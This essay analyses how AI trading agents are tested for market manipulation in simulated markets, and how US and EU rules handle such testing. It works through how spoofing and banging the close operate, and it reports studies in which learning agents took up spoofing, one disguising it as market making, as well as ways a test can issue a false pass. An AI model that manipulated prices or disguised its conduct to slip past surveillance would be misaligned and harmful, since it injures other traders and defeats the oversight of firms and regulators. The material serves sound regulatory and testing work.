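# Testing trading agents for market manipulation in simulated markets, and what a pass proves

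## The test and the conduct it looks for

A trading agent is software that decides for itself which orders to send to a financial market. It follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes (recent prices, other traders' orders, its own holdings) into its next order. The policy is usually learned, whereas most trading programs follow instructions that a person wrote. Some agents learn their policy through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward such as trading profit, and shift towards the actions that earned more of it. Others run on a language model.

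Market manipulation is, roughly, trading that misleads other participants or pushes a price to an artificial level. It can be profitable, so a learning program rewarded only for profit has no reason to avoid it. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM, which supervises Dutch financial markets, describes how a self-learning algorithm might find that placing buy orders helps it sell at a better price, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone. The AFM adds that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread, so there is still time to decide how to check such agents before they trade real money. One option is to test them in a simulator, a program that imitates an exchange and sometimes the other traders on it. Whether passing such a test should count as compliance with the law depends on what manipulation is, which is easier to explain after describing how an exchange works.

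### The order book

Most share and futures exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of unexecuted buy and sell orders. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept. Buy orders in the book are bids, and sell orders are offers. An order that finds no match on arrival waits in the book as a resting order, and its sender can cancel it at any moment before it trades. The matching engine, the exchange's program for pairing buyers with sellers, serves the best price first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. A small book might look like this:

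| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | $10.04 | 600 |
| Offer | $10.03 | 400 |
| Offer | $10.02 | 200 |
| Bid | $10.00 | 300 |
| Bid | $9.99 | 500 |
| Bid | $9.98 | 400 |

The best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, so the midpoint is $10.01. If a trader sends an order to buy 300 shares at up to $10.03, the engine fills 200 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.03. The best offer is then $10.03, so the midpoint has risen by half a cent. That rise is market impact, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause.

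Resting orders affect prices too, because other traders can see them. When bids far outweigh offers, many short-term traders expect the price to rise and buy before it does. So an order can move the price without being filled, and cancelling it costs the sender little or nothing. Most cancellations are innocent, though. Market makers, the firms that quote both a bid and an offer and earn the difference, cancel and replace their quotes whenever the price moves.

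### What a manipulating agent could do

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. An agent with 200 shares to sell in the book above could sell them at once for $10.00 each. Instead, it offers them at $10.02 and then bids for 2,000 shares at $9.99. The book held 1,200 shares on each side and now shows 3,200 bid for and 1,400 on offer. Buyers who expect a rise pay $10.02, first to the seller already in the queue and then to the agent. The agent then cancels its large bid, having made an extra $4, and can do the same again seconds later. The bid carried little risk, because sellers would have had to fill the 300 shares bid for at $10.00 before reaching it. Layering is the same conduct with the false orders spread over several prices, and lawyers often use the two words interchangeably.

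Trading programs have learned to spoof in simulated markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) summarises two studies. In one, a reinforcement-learning trader rewarded only for profit took up spoofing as long as it could place and cancel limit orders. In the other, a generative order-placement model learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as market making. The paper's conclusion that such spoofing "arises often" needs some care, because a simulator's designers decide how the simulated traders react to a lopsided order book, and so partly decide whether spoofing works.

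A manipulator can also push the price with real trades and profit on something else. Suppose the agent also holds a derivative contract that pays out on 100,000 shares at the day's last traded price. Just before the close, it buys all 1,200 shares on offer in the book above for $12,040. The last trade is at $10.04 when it might have been at $10.02, which makes the contract worth $2,000 more. If the agent sells the shares the next morning at $10.00, it loses $40 on them. Futures traders call this banging the close. In a simulator that includes the shares but not the contract, the agent can't profit this way, so a pass doesn't show whether it would bang the close when doing so is profitable.

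Sometimes the trader needs no second position, because the price responds unevenly to large and small orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study a market in which trading a quantity *v* in one step moves the price permanently by

f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ, with θ > 0 and 0 < δ < 1.

Because δ is below 1, an order four times as large moves the price less than four times as far. If δ were one half, four purchases of 100 shares would raise the price twice as much as a single sale of 400 would lower it. A trader can therefore buy in small pieces, sell in a large one, and finish with no shares and a profit, if the gain exceeds the extra cost of trading in bulk. This is called dynamic arbitrage, defined formally as a sequence of trades v₁, …, v_T that sums to zero and has a positive expected cash flow.

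Tsaknaki and colleagues then let a reinforcement-learning agent trade in this market for 21 steps without telling it the impact rule. They compared it with a conventional method that started from the correct formula and estimated its parameters from the same amount of data. At intermediate volatility, the agent found profitable round trips and did better than the conventional method. At low volatility, the conventional method did better, and at high volatility, neither found anything to exploit. "Manipulation" here has the economist's meaning of profiting from one's own impact. Every order in the model is a genuine trade, and whether a court would object depends on the legal definitions below.

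In a wash trade, the same owner is on both sides, so the trade creates the appearance of activity without any change in ownership. A firm could do this by accident if it runs two copies of one policy and they trade with each other, even though each copy's orders look ordinary on their own. The trade itself earns nothing, so the owner profits only if other traders take the volume as a sign of interest or a venue rewards volume.

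Tacit collusion is harder to classify. The AFM describes algorithms learning that rivals will only match an aggressive price cut, then settling into prices above the competitive level without communication or agreement. Investors pay for this through wider bid-offer spreads. Manipulation law fits it badly because no single order need mislead anyone. The European rules do cover people who act "in collaboration" to dominate supply or demand, but two policies that have merely adapted to each other are not obviously collaborating, and competition law also generally looks for an agreement or some other coordination. A tester could therefore find harm to prices but no clear offence. Testing for tacit collusion would also require several learning agents in the same simulator, because a single agent trading against fixed counterparties has no other learner to collude with.

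### Intent to cancel, or a misleading effect

US futures law defines spoofing by the trader's state of mind. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 amended the Commodity Exchange Act to prohibit "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In its guidance on this prohibition, the CFTC (2013), which regulates US futures and swaps markets, requires intent that goes beyond recklessness. Cancelling in a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful. The CFTC declined to interpret the prohibition as also requiring manipulative intent, so it need not prove that the trader wished to deceive. A single instance can count as spoofing, and a partial fill does not automatically rule it out. The threshold is lower for conduct around the close, where reckless disregard for orderly trading is enough.

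European Union law defines manipulation first by its effect. Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, covers any order or trade that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. This rule does not require any particular state of mind, but a trader has a defence if they show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The clause on spreading false information applies only to a person who knew or ought to have known it was false. The article names algorithmic strategies and covers orders that make it harder for others to tell which orders are genuine.

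An annex to the consolidated regulation (European Union, 2024) lists indicators for investigators to consider. They include orders that change the best bid or offer and are removed before execution, trades that leave beneficial ownership unchanged, quick reversals of position that make up a large share of the day's volume, and trading at the moments when venues calculate reference prices. None of these is necessarily manipulation in itself, but they are a natural starting point for a test because they all leave traces in a log of orders.

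Under the European rule, an investigator can ask whether the 2,000-share bid was likely to mislead and whether there was a legitimate reason for it. If the bid were for a futures contract on a US exchange, the investigator would have to show an intention to cancel it when it was placed. (For shares, US authorities have to use other provisions, such as the general anti-fraud rule in Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act.) With a human trader, the evidence of intent might be a chat message or an instruction to the programmer who built the tool. A learned policy is a large set of numbers that contains no such instruction, and its developers may have wanted only good returns.

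Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, a US law firm, discuss the difficulty in a *New York Law Journal* article on AI and financial markets, and advise firms to document what users intended and regularly audit their algorithms' trading. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, a doctoral thesis on the European rules, Azzutti (2024) argues that agents built with deep reinforcement learning can manipulate markets regardless of what any human intended, and recommends defining manipulation by harm.

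In a simulator, a tester can return the agent to the same moment many times, change one detail, and see what it does, which investigators cannot do with human traders. If the agent cancels its large bid whenever its own offer has sold, and otherwise leaves the bid in place, its policy contains something very like a plan to cancel. The CFTC already considers a person's pattern of trading and record of fills when it judges intent, so this kind of evidence is clearly relevant, though it is unsettled whether a court would accept a regularity in a policy as anyone's intention. A firm that saw its agent spoof in simulation and deployed it anyway would also struggle to describe the live spoofing as an accident.

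An agent's conduct can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose an agent places large bids that it is willing to have filled, but withdraws them at the first sign of volatility, so often that other traders regularly misjudge demand. This probably falls outside the US definition of spoofing but may still fall within the European one. Any report of a pass therefore has to state which definition the test used.

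### Three claims that a pass might support

In the proposed test, a tester connects the agent to a simulator, lets it trade through many runs, and creates situations in which manipulation would be profitable, such as having a large holding to sell in a thin order book. The simulator records every order and cancellation. The tester applies a criterion to the record, such as a limit on how often the agent cancels large orders after trading on the other side. If no run breaches the criterion, the agent passes, and the firm, exchange or regulator treats it as compliant.

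Simulated tests are appealing because compliance officers cannot read a learned policy like a list of rules, but anyone can inspect what the policy did. Spoofing in a simulator also harms no real traders.

"The agent passed" can mean any of three things. Let M(π, e) = 1 if policy π manipulates the market under conditions e, and 0 otherwise.

- The simulation claim: this version did not manipulate in the simulated runs. M(π, e) = 0 for each of the runs e₁, …, eₙ.
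- The live claim: this version would not manipulate in the real market. M(π, e) = 0 for the conditions it will actually meet.
- The training claim: the training procedure could not produce a version that would manipulate. M(π′, e) = 0 in live conditions for every policy π′ that the same procedure might yield, with other random starting values, newer data or another round of training.

The test shows whether an agent manipulates the simulated market, but only in ways its criterion can detect. Legal liability depends on how the agent trades in live markets, because trading in a simulator is not illegal.

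The training claim matters because firms retrain their agents. The AFM notes that later training can wear away earlier safeguards, and holds that firms need to be able to show that their safeguards still work after deployment and retraining. The experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues shows that a change in volatility can be enough to change what an agent learns. They used the same type of learning algorithm and the same impact rule, and found manipulation at intermediate volatility but none at high volatility. A firm that tested only the agent from the high-volatility market would have learned nothing about the agent it might get by retraining in a calmer one. Nobody can examine every policy a training procedure might produce, so the practical substitute is to test each new version. A pass establishes the simulation claim for that version, but doesn't show that the result carries over to live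 trading.

### From a simulated pass to live conduct

The simulation claim supports the live claim only if five conditions hold. If any one of them does not, the test can pass an agent that would manipulate the live market (a false pass) or fail an agent that would trade lawfully (a false alarm).

| Condition | How a false pass arises | How a false alarm arises |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation pays in the simulator where it pays in reality | Simulated traders ignore a false bid, so the agent never learns to use one | Simulated prices move too easily, and the agent picks up a trick it would drop in a real market |
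| The runs cover rare conditions | The agent behaves in calm trading and spoofs when the book is thin | The agent misbehaves only in a crash that no real market would produce |
| The search finds the conduct | The agent would manipulate in a situation that nobody tried | The search retrains the agent until it no longer resembles the one the firm would deploy |
| The criterion recognises the conduct | The agent spreads its false orders so that no threshold trips | The criterion counts a market maker's ordinary cancellations |
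| The live agent and market match those in the test | Retraining or new counterparties change the agent's conduct after the pass | The live system has an order limit, absent from the test, that would have blocked the conduct |

Some direct evidence supports the condition about what is profitable. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Mizuta built a trader with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new strategies from the most successful earlier ones. When the trader's orders moved the simulated price, manipulation emerged as its best strategy, though Mizuta had not intended this. Mizuta also ran the case where the trader's orders did not affect the price, as when a firm tests a strategy against past prices, and concluded that a trader that learns this way may never discover manipulation. The study covered eleven situations with one set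 of simulated counterparties, and Mizuta says that judging how easily such a program finds manipulation would take many more runs. But more runs are hardly needed to show that a program cannot learn to profit from an effect that its training market lacks.

How much a lack of price impact weakens a test depends on whether the agent is still learning. If the agent learns in the simulator, a market without price impact gives it no incentive to spoof, so a pass is close to worthless. If the agent arrives with a finished policy that already spoofs, it may place the same false orders in any simulator that shows it a familiar order book, whether or not they are profitable. The tester's main worry is then whether the simulated book looks enough like the real one to trigger the spoofing. A language-model agent that adjusts its plan to recent results falls somewhere between, since it may try a false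 order, see no response and give up, then try again in a live market that does respond.

The conditions also interact. Letting the agent learn under more temptation widens the search, but makes the test depend more on the simulated price response, because a learning agent will exploit any flaw in it. A stricter criterion catches more disguised spoofing of the kind *The Agentic Regulator* reports, but also fails more honest market makers. Even if the tester handles the other four conditions well, the test matches live trading less and less from the day of deployment, as the firm updates the policy and other firms adapt to it. The AFM therefore wants regulators to monitor these models in live execution and not rely solely on the constraints firms build in.

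## What the law already requires firms to test

Trading firms had legal duties to test and control their software long before anyone proposed testing a learning agent for manipulation. Most of those duties concern malfunctions and disorderly trading, not manipulation. A malfunction occurs when software does something its developers did not intend, such as sending the same order a thousand times. Disorderly trading disrupts the market for everyone, as when a burst of selling cuts a price by 10% in a minute, and it can happen even when the software has no fault.

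An agent can manipulate a market without malfunctioning or causing disorder. The agent that bid for 2,000 shares in order to sell 200 was working as built. All its messages were valid, and the price moved by a couple of cents, so it would pass a test that looks only for faults and disorder. For each existing rule, it therefore matters what problem firms must look for and how closely the test market must resemble the real one, since a false bid only works on traders who respond to it.

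### American rules on share trading

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so through them. They must have controls that stop an order before it reaches the exchange if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is outside set limits, or if it looks like a duplicate. Their surveillance staff must also receive reports of trades immediately after execution. Each year the firm must review these controls and its chief executive must certify them.

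These controls filter orders, and they work the same way whether an order came from a person, a simple program or a learned policy. The rule does not require a firm to run the program in a test market first. Such a filter also cannot easily recognise spoofing, which depends on how several orders relate to each other. The 2,000-share bid at $9.99 is worth $19,980, sits one cent below the best bid and does not duplicate another order. A broker would have to set its limits extremely low to stop it.

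The SEC first enforced the rule after an accident at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The update reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, so orders carrying the flag started Power Peg when they reached that server on 1 August 2012.

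The old function, Power Peg, should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. The server therefore kept sending child orders for customers whose orders were already complete. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders to the market and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A malfunction caused this disorderly trading, and the SEC did not accuse Knight of manipulation.

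A simulated market would probably not have prevented this. The new code worked and would have passed a test, but the trouble came from a server running different code. A firm that tests a trading agent faces the same risk, because it might deploy a different version of the policy or connect the right version to a different data feed.

The SEC found, among other things, that Knight lacked adequate procedures for testing and deploying code. It has therefore read some duty to test into a rule whose text is about order controls. That duty is to make sure software does what the firm intended, so it would help little against an agent whose developers had only asked for profit.

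Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires testing of the market's infrastructure. It covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems and a few similar bodies. They must test the capacity and resilience of their systems and include some of their members in tests of backup arrangements. The regulation does not cover firms that only trade on an exchange. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

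Brokers get more specific advice from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises them. Its Regulatory Notice 15-09, issued in March 2015, recommends that firms using trading algorithms develop software away from live systems, test it before use and introduce it gradually. FINRA also reminds firms that they must supervise algorithmic trading for breaches of securities law and FINRA's own rules, including the rules against manipulation. But the notice is guidance, and it largely separates testing, which is meant to confirm that the code works as intended, from supervision, which is meant to find misconduct in the firm's trading.

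US regulators have since addressed AI without changing this arrangement much. In December 2024, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding firms that existing obligations apply when they use AI. In June 2025, the SEC also withdrew a 2023 proposal on "predictive data analytics", but that proposal covered conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use such technology with investors and would not have required tests for manipulation either. FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act beyond their authority, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to decisions that harm investors or markets. It does not set out a test for that.

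### Regulation AT, the rule the CFTC withdrew

The CFTC once proposed a general duty to test trading algorithms. Under its Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which it published in 2015, covered firms would have had to do the following:

- keep their development systems separate from live trading;
- test all trading code, and every change to it, before use, both internally and on each exchange where it would trade;
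- regularly back-test their algorithms, which means running them against historical orders, messages and trades;
- regularly stress-test them under a variety of market conditions.

The proposal would have required tests to look for circumstances that might lead to an "Algorithmic Trading Event". The definition covered market disruptions and any event in which a firm's algorithmic trading broke the Commodity Exchange Act, CFTC regulations or an exchange's rules. Spoofing breaks the Act, so read literally, the proposal would have required firms to look for circumstances in which their own programs might spoof, and to do so before deployment. No American rule now in force requires this.

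Exchanges would also have had to provide a test environment in which firms could simulate live trading, with access to historical data. This arrangement is sensible for malfunctions, because the exchange knows its own matching engine best. It is less convincing for manipulation because, as Mizuta argued, an agent that learns from recorded orders may never discover how to manipulate the market. A firm could have complied fully with the back-testing requirement and still missed manipulation, which the definition of an event included.

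Firms objected much less to that than to a requirement to keep their source code in a repository that the CFTC and the Department of Justice could inspect without a subpoena. Source code is often a trading firm's most valuable secret, and firms feared both leaks and the precedent. They also complained that the definitions covered too many firms, and that detailed rules would become outdated and cost too much. In 2016 the CFTC issued a supplement that would have limited the requirements to firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. Regulators would also have needed either a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners to get source code. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo dissented, still objecting to the treatment of source code, and he led the agency from early 2017. The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020.

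Three principles for exchanges replaced it. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies linked to electronic trading. It must also apply its own risk controls to every electronic order before the order can trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange may include testing in its rules, but the principles do not describe a test. They also cover disruption, not manipulation. Exchanges have separate duties to watch for manipulation, which they carry out mainly by monitoring actual trading.

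The withdrawal left a gap in testing requirements that had little to do with the argument over source code. Testers need an agent's orders, not its code, so a future rule could keep the duty to test for breaches without requiring a source code repository.

### The European testing rules

The European Union kept the kind of detailed duties that the CFTC abandoned. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6, sets them out and adds detail to MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial instruments. RTS 6 applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade, whether or not those algorithms learn, and the United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU.

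Under Article 5, a firm must have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and someone whom senior management has designated must authorise the release. The method has to ensure that the algorithm:

- does not behave in an unintended manner;
- complies with the firm's obligations under RTS 6 itself;
- complies with the rules and systems of the trading venues it uses;
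- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off there if necessary.

RTS 6's list of what firms must test does not mention manipulation. One way to include it is through the item on trading venues' rules and systems, since venues generally forbid manipulation and an algorithm that spoofs breaks their rules. But Article 7, which requires firms to test in an environment separate from live trading, covers every item on the list except that one. Article 6 instead requires conformance testing, in which a firm connects its algorithm to the venue's system and checks that it interacts properly with the matching engine and processes the venue's data correctly. A spoofing agent would pass this test, because spoofing works only with valid orders.

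The other way is to treat spoofing as "unintended" behaviour, which it seems to be if the firm's developers never wanted the agent to spoof. But a test for unintended behaviour needs a statement of what the firm did intend. If the specification says only that the agent should maximise profit within certain risk limits, a profitable spoofer meets it. A tester could fail the spoofer if the specification said that the agent should place only orders it is willing to trade. The scope of the duty therefore depends partly on what the firm wrote down. A supervisor might not accept that a firm can narrow its duty by writing less, but Article 5 does not settle the point.

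RTS 6's testing requirements apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) exempts programs that only decide what to buy or sell, if people then execute the orders by non-automated means. A language model that recommends trades to a human dealer could therefore fall outside the testing rules, even if the dealer follows every recommendation.

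The remaining duties limit the damage an algorithm can do, or check on it afterwards. Article 8 requires firms to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The recital on this article recommends cautious limits and closer monitoring at first. These limits would reduce the harm from a manipulative agent but would not identify it. With a limit of 1,000 shares an order, the agent could split its 2,000-share bid in two.

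Article 9 requires the firm's risk managers to assess and validate its algorithms, governance and overall compliance each year. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, audit the resulting report, and senior managers approve it. The assessment includes stress tests under Article 10, in which the firm must run its systems at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume.

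The article refers to withstanding "increased order flows or market stresses", but the two tests it specifies measure only capacity. A system can process 80 million messages flawlessly even if a tenth of them are false bids. It could also pass without being tested with a thin order book or a falling price, the conditions most likely to change what a learning agent does. Article 5 requires firms to make sure that algorithms work in stressed markets. This is closer to what a manipulation test needs, but the article sets no figures for it.

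### Manipulation as a matter for surveillance

RTS 6's rules on manipulation apply to live trading. Article 13 requires a firm to monitor all activity in its trading systems for signs of manipulation, as the Market Abuse Regulation defines it. The firm needs an automated system that covers all its orders and can replay them afterwards. Every year it has to review whether the system produces too many false alerts or misses too much. Staff report anything suspicious to the compliance department, which may have to notify the venue or the regulator.

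Article 16 requires alerts for unexpected or disorderly activity within five seconds, but surveillance alerts for manipulation can wait until the beginning of the next trading day, or the end of that next day if the process is partly manual. Most cancellations are innocent, and the delay gives an analyst time to look at what else the firm was doing. But an agent that spoofed every ten seconds through an eight-and-a-half-hour session could do so about 3,000 times before the first alert.

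European law requires firms to test an algorithm for faults and disorder before deployment, and to look for manipulation in what it has done afterwards. This makes sense for a program that follows written instructions, because someone at the firm can read them and see whether they describe spoofing, and testing the program wouldn't reveal a person's intent to misuse it. The recital on market abuse asks firms to monitor that their systems "cannot be used for any purpose" contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. This wording implies a person who has the purpose and uses the system to achieve it. With a learned policy, there may be no such person, and there are no readable instructions.

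Article 13 offers a way to close part of the gap. A surveillance system that can replay and analyse live orders could do the same with the order log from a simulated market. RTS 6 does not require firms to run it on test data, but the firm has already paid for the software and tuned it to its own trading. If an agent triggered a spoofing alert in simulation, the firm would know before any real trader lost money. The absence of alerts would be less informative, since the software might miss in simulation whatever it misses in live trading.

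### How realistic the test market has to be

RTS 6 sets few requirements for the testing environment. A firm must keep it separate from its live systems and adapt its testing methods to the venues and markets where the algorithm will trade. It may build the environment itself or use one from a venue, a vendor or the broker that gives it market access. Article 7 defines the live or "production" environment by listing its parts, including hardware, software, market data, connections to venues and risk controls. The list doesn't include other traders, so a firm could reproduce every item on it and still have a test market in which no other traders react to the algorithm.

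Trading venues face a stronger standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires venues to help their members test algorithms against disorderly conditions. One option, set out in its second chapter, *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, is a simulation facility that must "reproduce as realistically as possible the production environment, including disorderly trading conditions". The mention of disorderly conditions implies at least some attention to how a market behaves, not just to its technical systems. But the regulation does not explain how to measure realism or specify whether simulated participants should react to the algorithm under test, which is the feature a test for spoofing depends on most.

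A venue's easier option is to offer testing symbols, which are dummy instruments that members can trade to try out their algorithms. According to the recitals, these are enough. The venue has to publish the specifications of a dummy instrument in as much detail as those of a real one. The specifications include the smallest price step, for example, but not who else will be trading. The other orders in a dummy instrument come from the venue or from whoever else is testing, and a false bid may get no response.

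The rules' strongest language on realism applies to a testing facility that members do not have to use. Members must certify to the venue that they have tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how, but under the recitals the venue has no obligation to check whether the method was adequate or what the result was. The certificate covers disorder and not manipulation, so a venue that received one for an agent trained to maximise profit would learn nothing from it about spoofing.

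### Learning agents and retraining

RTS 6 was written when most algorithms changed because a programmer changed them. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a briefing on how to supervise algorithmic trading. ESMA (2026) describes it as a non-binding tool to help the EU's national regulators take the same approach.

The briefing is wider than RTS 6 in one respect. ESMA writes that firms must test their algorithms to avoid contributing to disorderly markets "or facilitating abusive practices". Abusive practices include manipulation, so a supervisor who follows the briefing could reasonably ask a firm what it had done to test for it. But the briefing gives no method for such a test. It names conformance tests, stress tests and scenario analysis, and explains only the stress tests in any detail, repeating the rule of twice the six-month peak. ESMA recognises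 that doubling the trading volume is harder than doubling the number of messages, because the test has to run through the whole process from creating an order to settling the paperwork, and it accepts a reasonable level of assurance.

The rules on retesting matter more for a learning agent. Firms must test again after every "material change", which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component as an example, alongside new decision rules, new markets and new data sources, but says only that it is good practice to "consider" retesting when such things change. A firm could argue that a light retraining had not altered the agent's behaviour, but it would need some evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to run the test again.

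The briefing also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If nightly updates each make an agent's typical order 1% larger, its orders double in 70 nights. Orders that were too small to move the price may then be large enough for the agent to profit from moving it. A firm could sensibly compare each version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with the previous night's. The briefing does not set a threshold for a material change, and one would be hard to set for manipulation, because a tiny change in a policy's parameters can change what the agent does at a particular moment, such as the last minute of trading.

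The briefing mostly applies existing articles to AI. Firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Because compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm is responsible for explaining how AI affects their decisions. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. Firms using such tools have a reason to invest in simulation, because showing what an agent does in a thousand situations partly substitutes for showing why. The briefing does not make clear whether supervisors would accept that substitute.

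The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap either. It imposes strict duties, including formal assessments before a product reaches the market, on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Trading algorithms are not currently on the high-risk list, though the EU reviews it every year. CMS expects that adding them would significantly affect the competitiveness of EU financial markets, and notes that regulators have lately preferred to fit AI into existing financial rules.

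One recommendation in the briefing would have helped Knight. When an algorithm splits a large order into child orders, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total against the size of the original order, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. The briefing also calls it good practice for firms, where feasible, to measure the market impact of their orders during trading and adjust their limits accordingly. A firm that did this would collect the data it needs to make simulated prices respond realistically to its orders.

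Two months later, the AFM went further than ESMA on manipulation. Its study proposes that firms keep, at minimum, records of model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective, and interventions, to support the evidence the AFM wants on safeguards after retraining. The record of objectives is particularly useful for a manipulation test. If a firm changed the reward from "minimise trading costs" to "maximise profit", the tester would know from the record that an earlier pass came from an agent with different incentives.

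The AFM also wants firms to test how AI models behave when many of them react to the same signal in the same way, and links this to the existing RTS 6 duty on disorderly trading. Two firms' agents could each pass alone and still set off a crash together if both were trained to sell on the same warning sign. Testing one agent at a time cannot reveal this, and a firm doesn't normally have its competitors' agents to test against. The AFM presents the study as exploratory, so these are proposals for debate rather than requirements. They are still the clearest request from any of these regulators for evidence about manipulation by learning agents, though the AFM doesn't say what that evidence should consist of.

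### What firms actually test

Much of the available evidence on practice comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, against the requirements of RTS 6. It read their self-assessments and validation reports, requested further data and met the firms. The sample is small and leaves out banks and brokers. The FCA reports its findings as applying to "some" or "many" firms, so the review is better evidence of which practices exist than of how common they are.

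Most of the firms tested algorithms in simulators they had built themselves, using invented stress scenarios, past periods of market stress, or both. The better firms added new episodes of stress to their data soon after they happened, and ran simulations regularly rather than only before a release. At some firms the simulations were unsophisticated or covered few kinds of market. Firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulation testing, and some did not understand well how the algorithm had been developed. A firm that bought a trading agent this way would be responsible to the regulator for a test it had not run and might not be able to judge.

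The finding most relevant to manipulation is that some firms focused their tests on whether the algorithm operated effectively, and considered conduct risks, which include market abuse, more thoroughly in post-trade surveillance than in testing. RTS 6 divides the work the same way, so firms had some reason to think this was enough. The FCA disagrees, and asks all firms to consider conduct risks throughout development and testing. A 2018 review had already identified the consideration of conduct risk as an area for improvement, so the problem has lasted at least seven years.

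The review created no new requirements, but the FCA gave every firm individual feedback. It later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had sought attestations from two of the firms. These are formal confirmations that a firm will make the necessary improvements. The FCA did not disclose whether either case involved conduct risk.

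Many firms in the review kept a detailed inventory of their algorithms, with a description of each one's intended behaviour, a good practice that would make testing for manipulation easier. If a market-making agent was described as quoting prices at which it is willing to trade, a run of large bids that it always withdrew before anyone could sell to it would be unintended behaviour under Article 5. The existing rules would then require the firm to test for it.

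### The rules compared

| Rule or document | Status | Malfunction | Disorderly trading | Manipulation | Realism of the test market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule (US) | Binding on brokers and dealers | Order filters, plus code testing as the SEC applied the rule to Knight | Order filters | Left to surveillance after trades | Not covered |
| Regulation SCI (US) | Binding on exchanges and similar bodies | Tests of their own systems | Capacity tests | Not tested | Not covered |
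| FINRA Notice 15-09 (US) | Guidance | Testing before use | Testing and gradual release | Left to supervision of trading | Separate from live systems |
| Regulation AT (US) | Withdrawn in 2020 | Testing before use | Stress tests and back-tests | Included, through breaches of the Act | Exchange facility to simulate live trading, with historical data |
| CFTC risk principles (US) | Binding on exchanges | Order controls | Order controls | Not covered; separate surveillance duties | Not covered |
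| RTS 6 (EU, UK) | Binding on investment firms | Testing before use | Testing before use | Surveillance of live trading | Separate from live systems and adapted to the market |
| RTS 7 (EU) | Binding on venues | Conformance tests | Test facilities, which members need not use | Not tested | "As realistically as possible", or dummy instruments |
| ESMA briefing (EU) | Non-binding | Retesting after material change | Retesting after material change | Mentioned, without a method | Not covered |
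| FCA review (UK) | Observations on existing rules | Simulation before use | Wide range of stress scenarios | Firms should consider it during testing | Recent episodes of stress as good practice |
| AFM study (Netherlands) | Exploratory | Records of versions and retraining | Tests of models that react alike | Evidence that safeguards survive retraining | Not covered |

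## Choosing between replayed history and a market that reacts

Existing rules let firms decide whether anyone in the test market responds to the agent. In a historical replay, the simulator plays back the orders that real traders sent on a past day, and the agent trades among them. In a reactive simulator, background agents (programs that play the other traders) choose their orders during the simulation, so they can respond to what the agent does. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes replay as by far the most prevalent method, and the CFTC also had replay in mind when it proposed compulsory back-tests.

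### How a replay handles an order

A replay needs a file of messages from an exchange, listing each new order, cancellation and trade with the moment it happened. Balch and colleagues used one that covers a single hour of trading and contains 86,615 events. The simulator works through such a file like this:

1. It rebuilds the order book as it stood at the start.
2. It applies the recorded messages in order of time, so the book changes as it did on the day.
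3. If the agent sends an order that can trade at once, the simulator fills it from the orders in the book at that moment.
4. If the agent's order has to wait, the simulator works out whether anyone would have traded with it.
5. It applies the next recorded message, whatever the agent has done.

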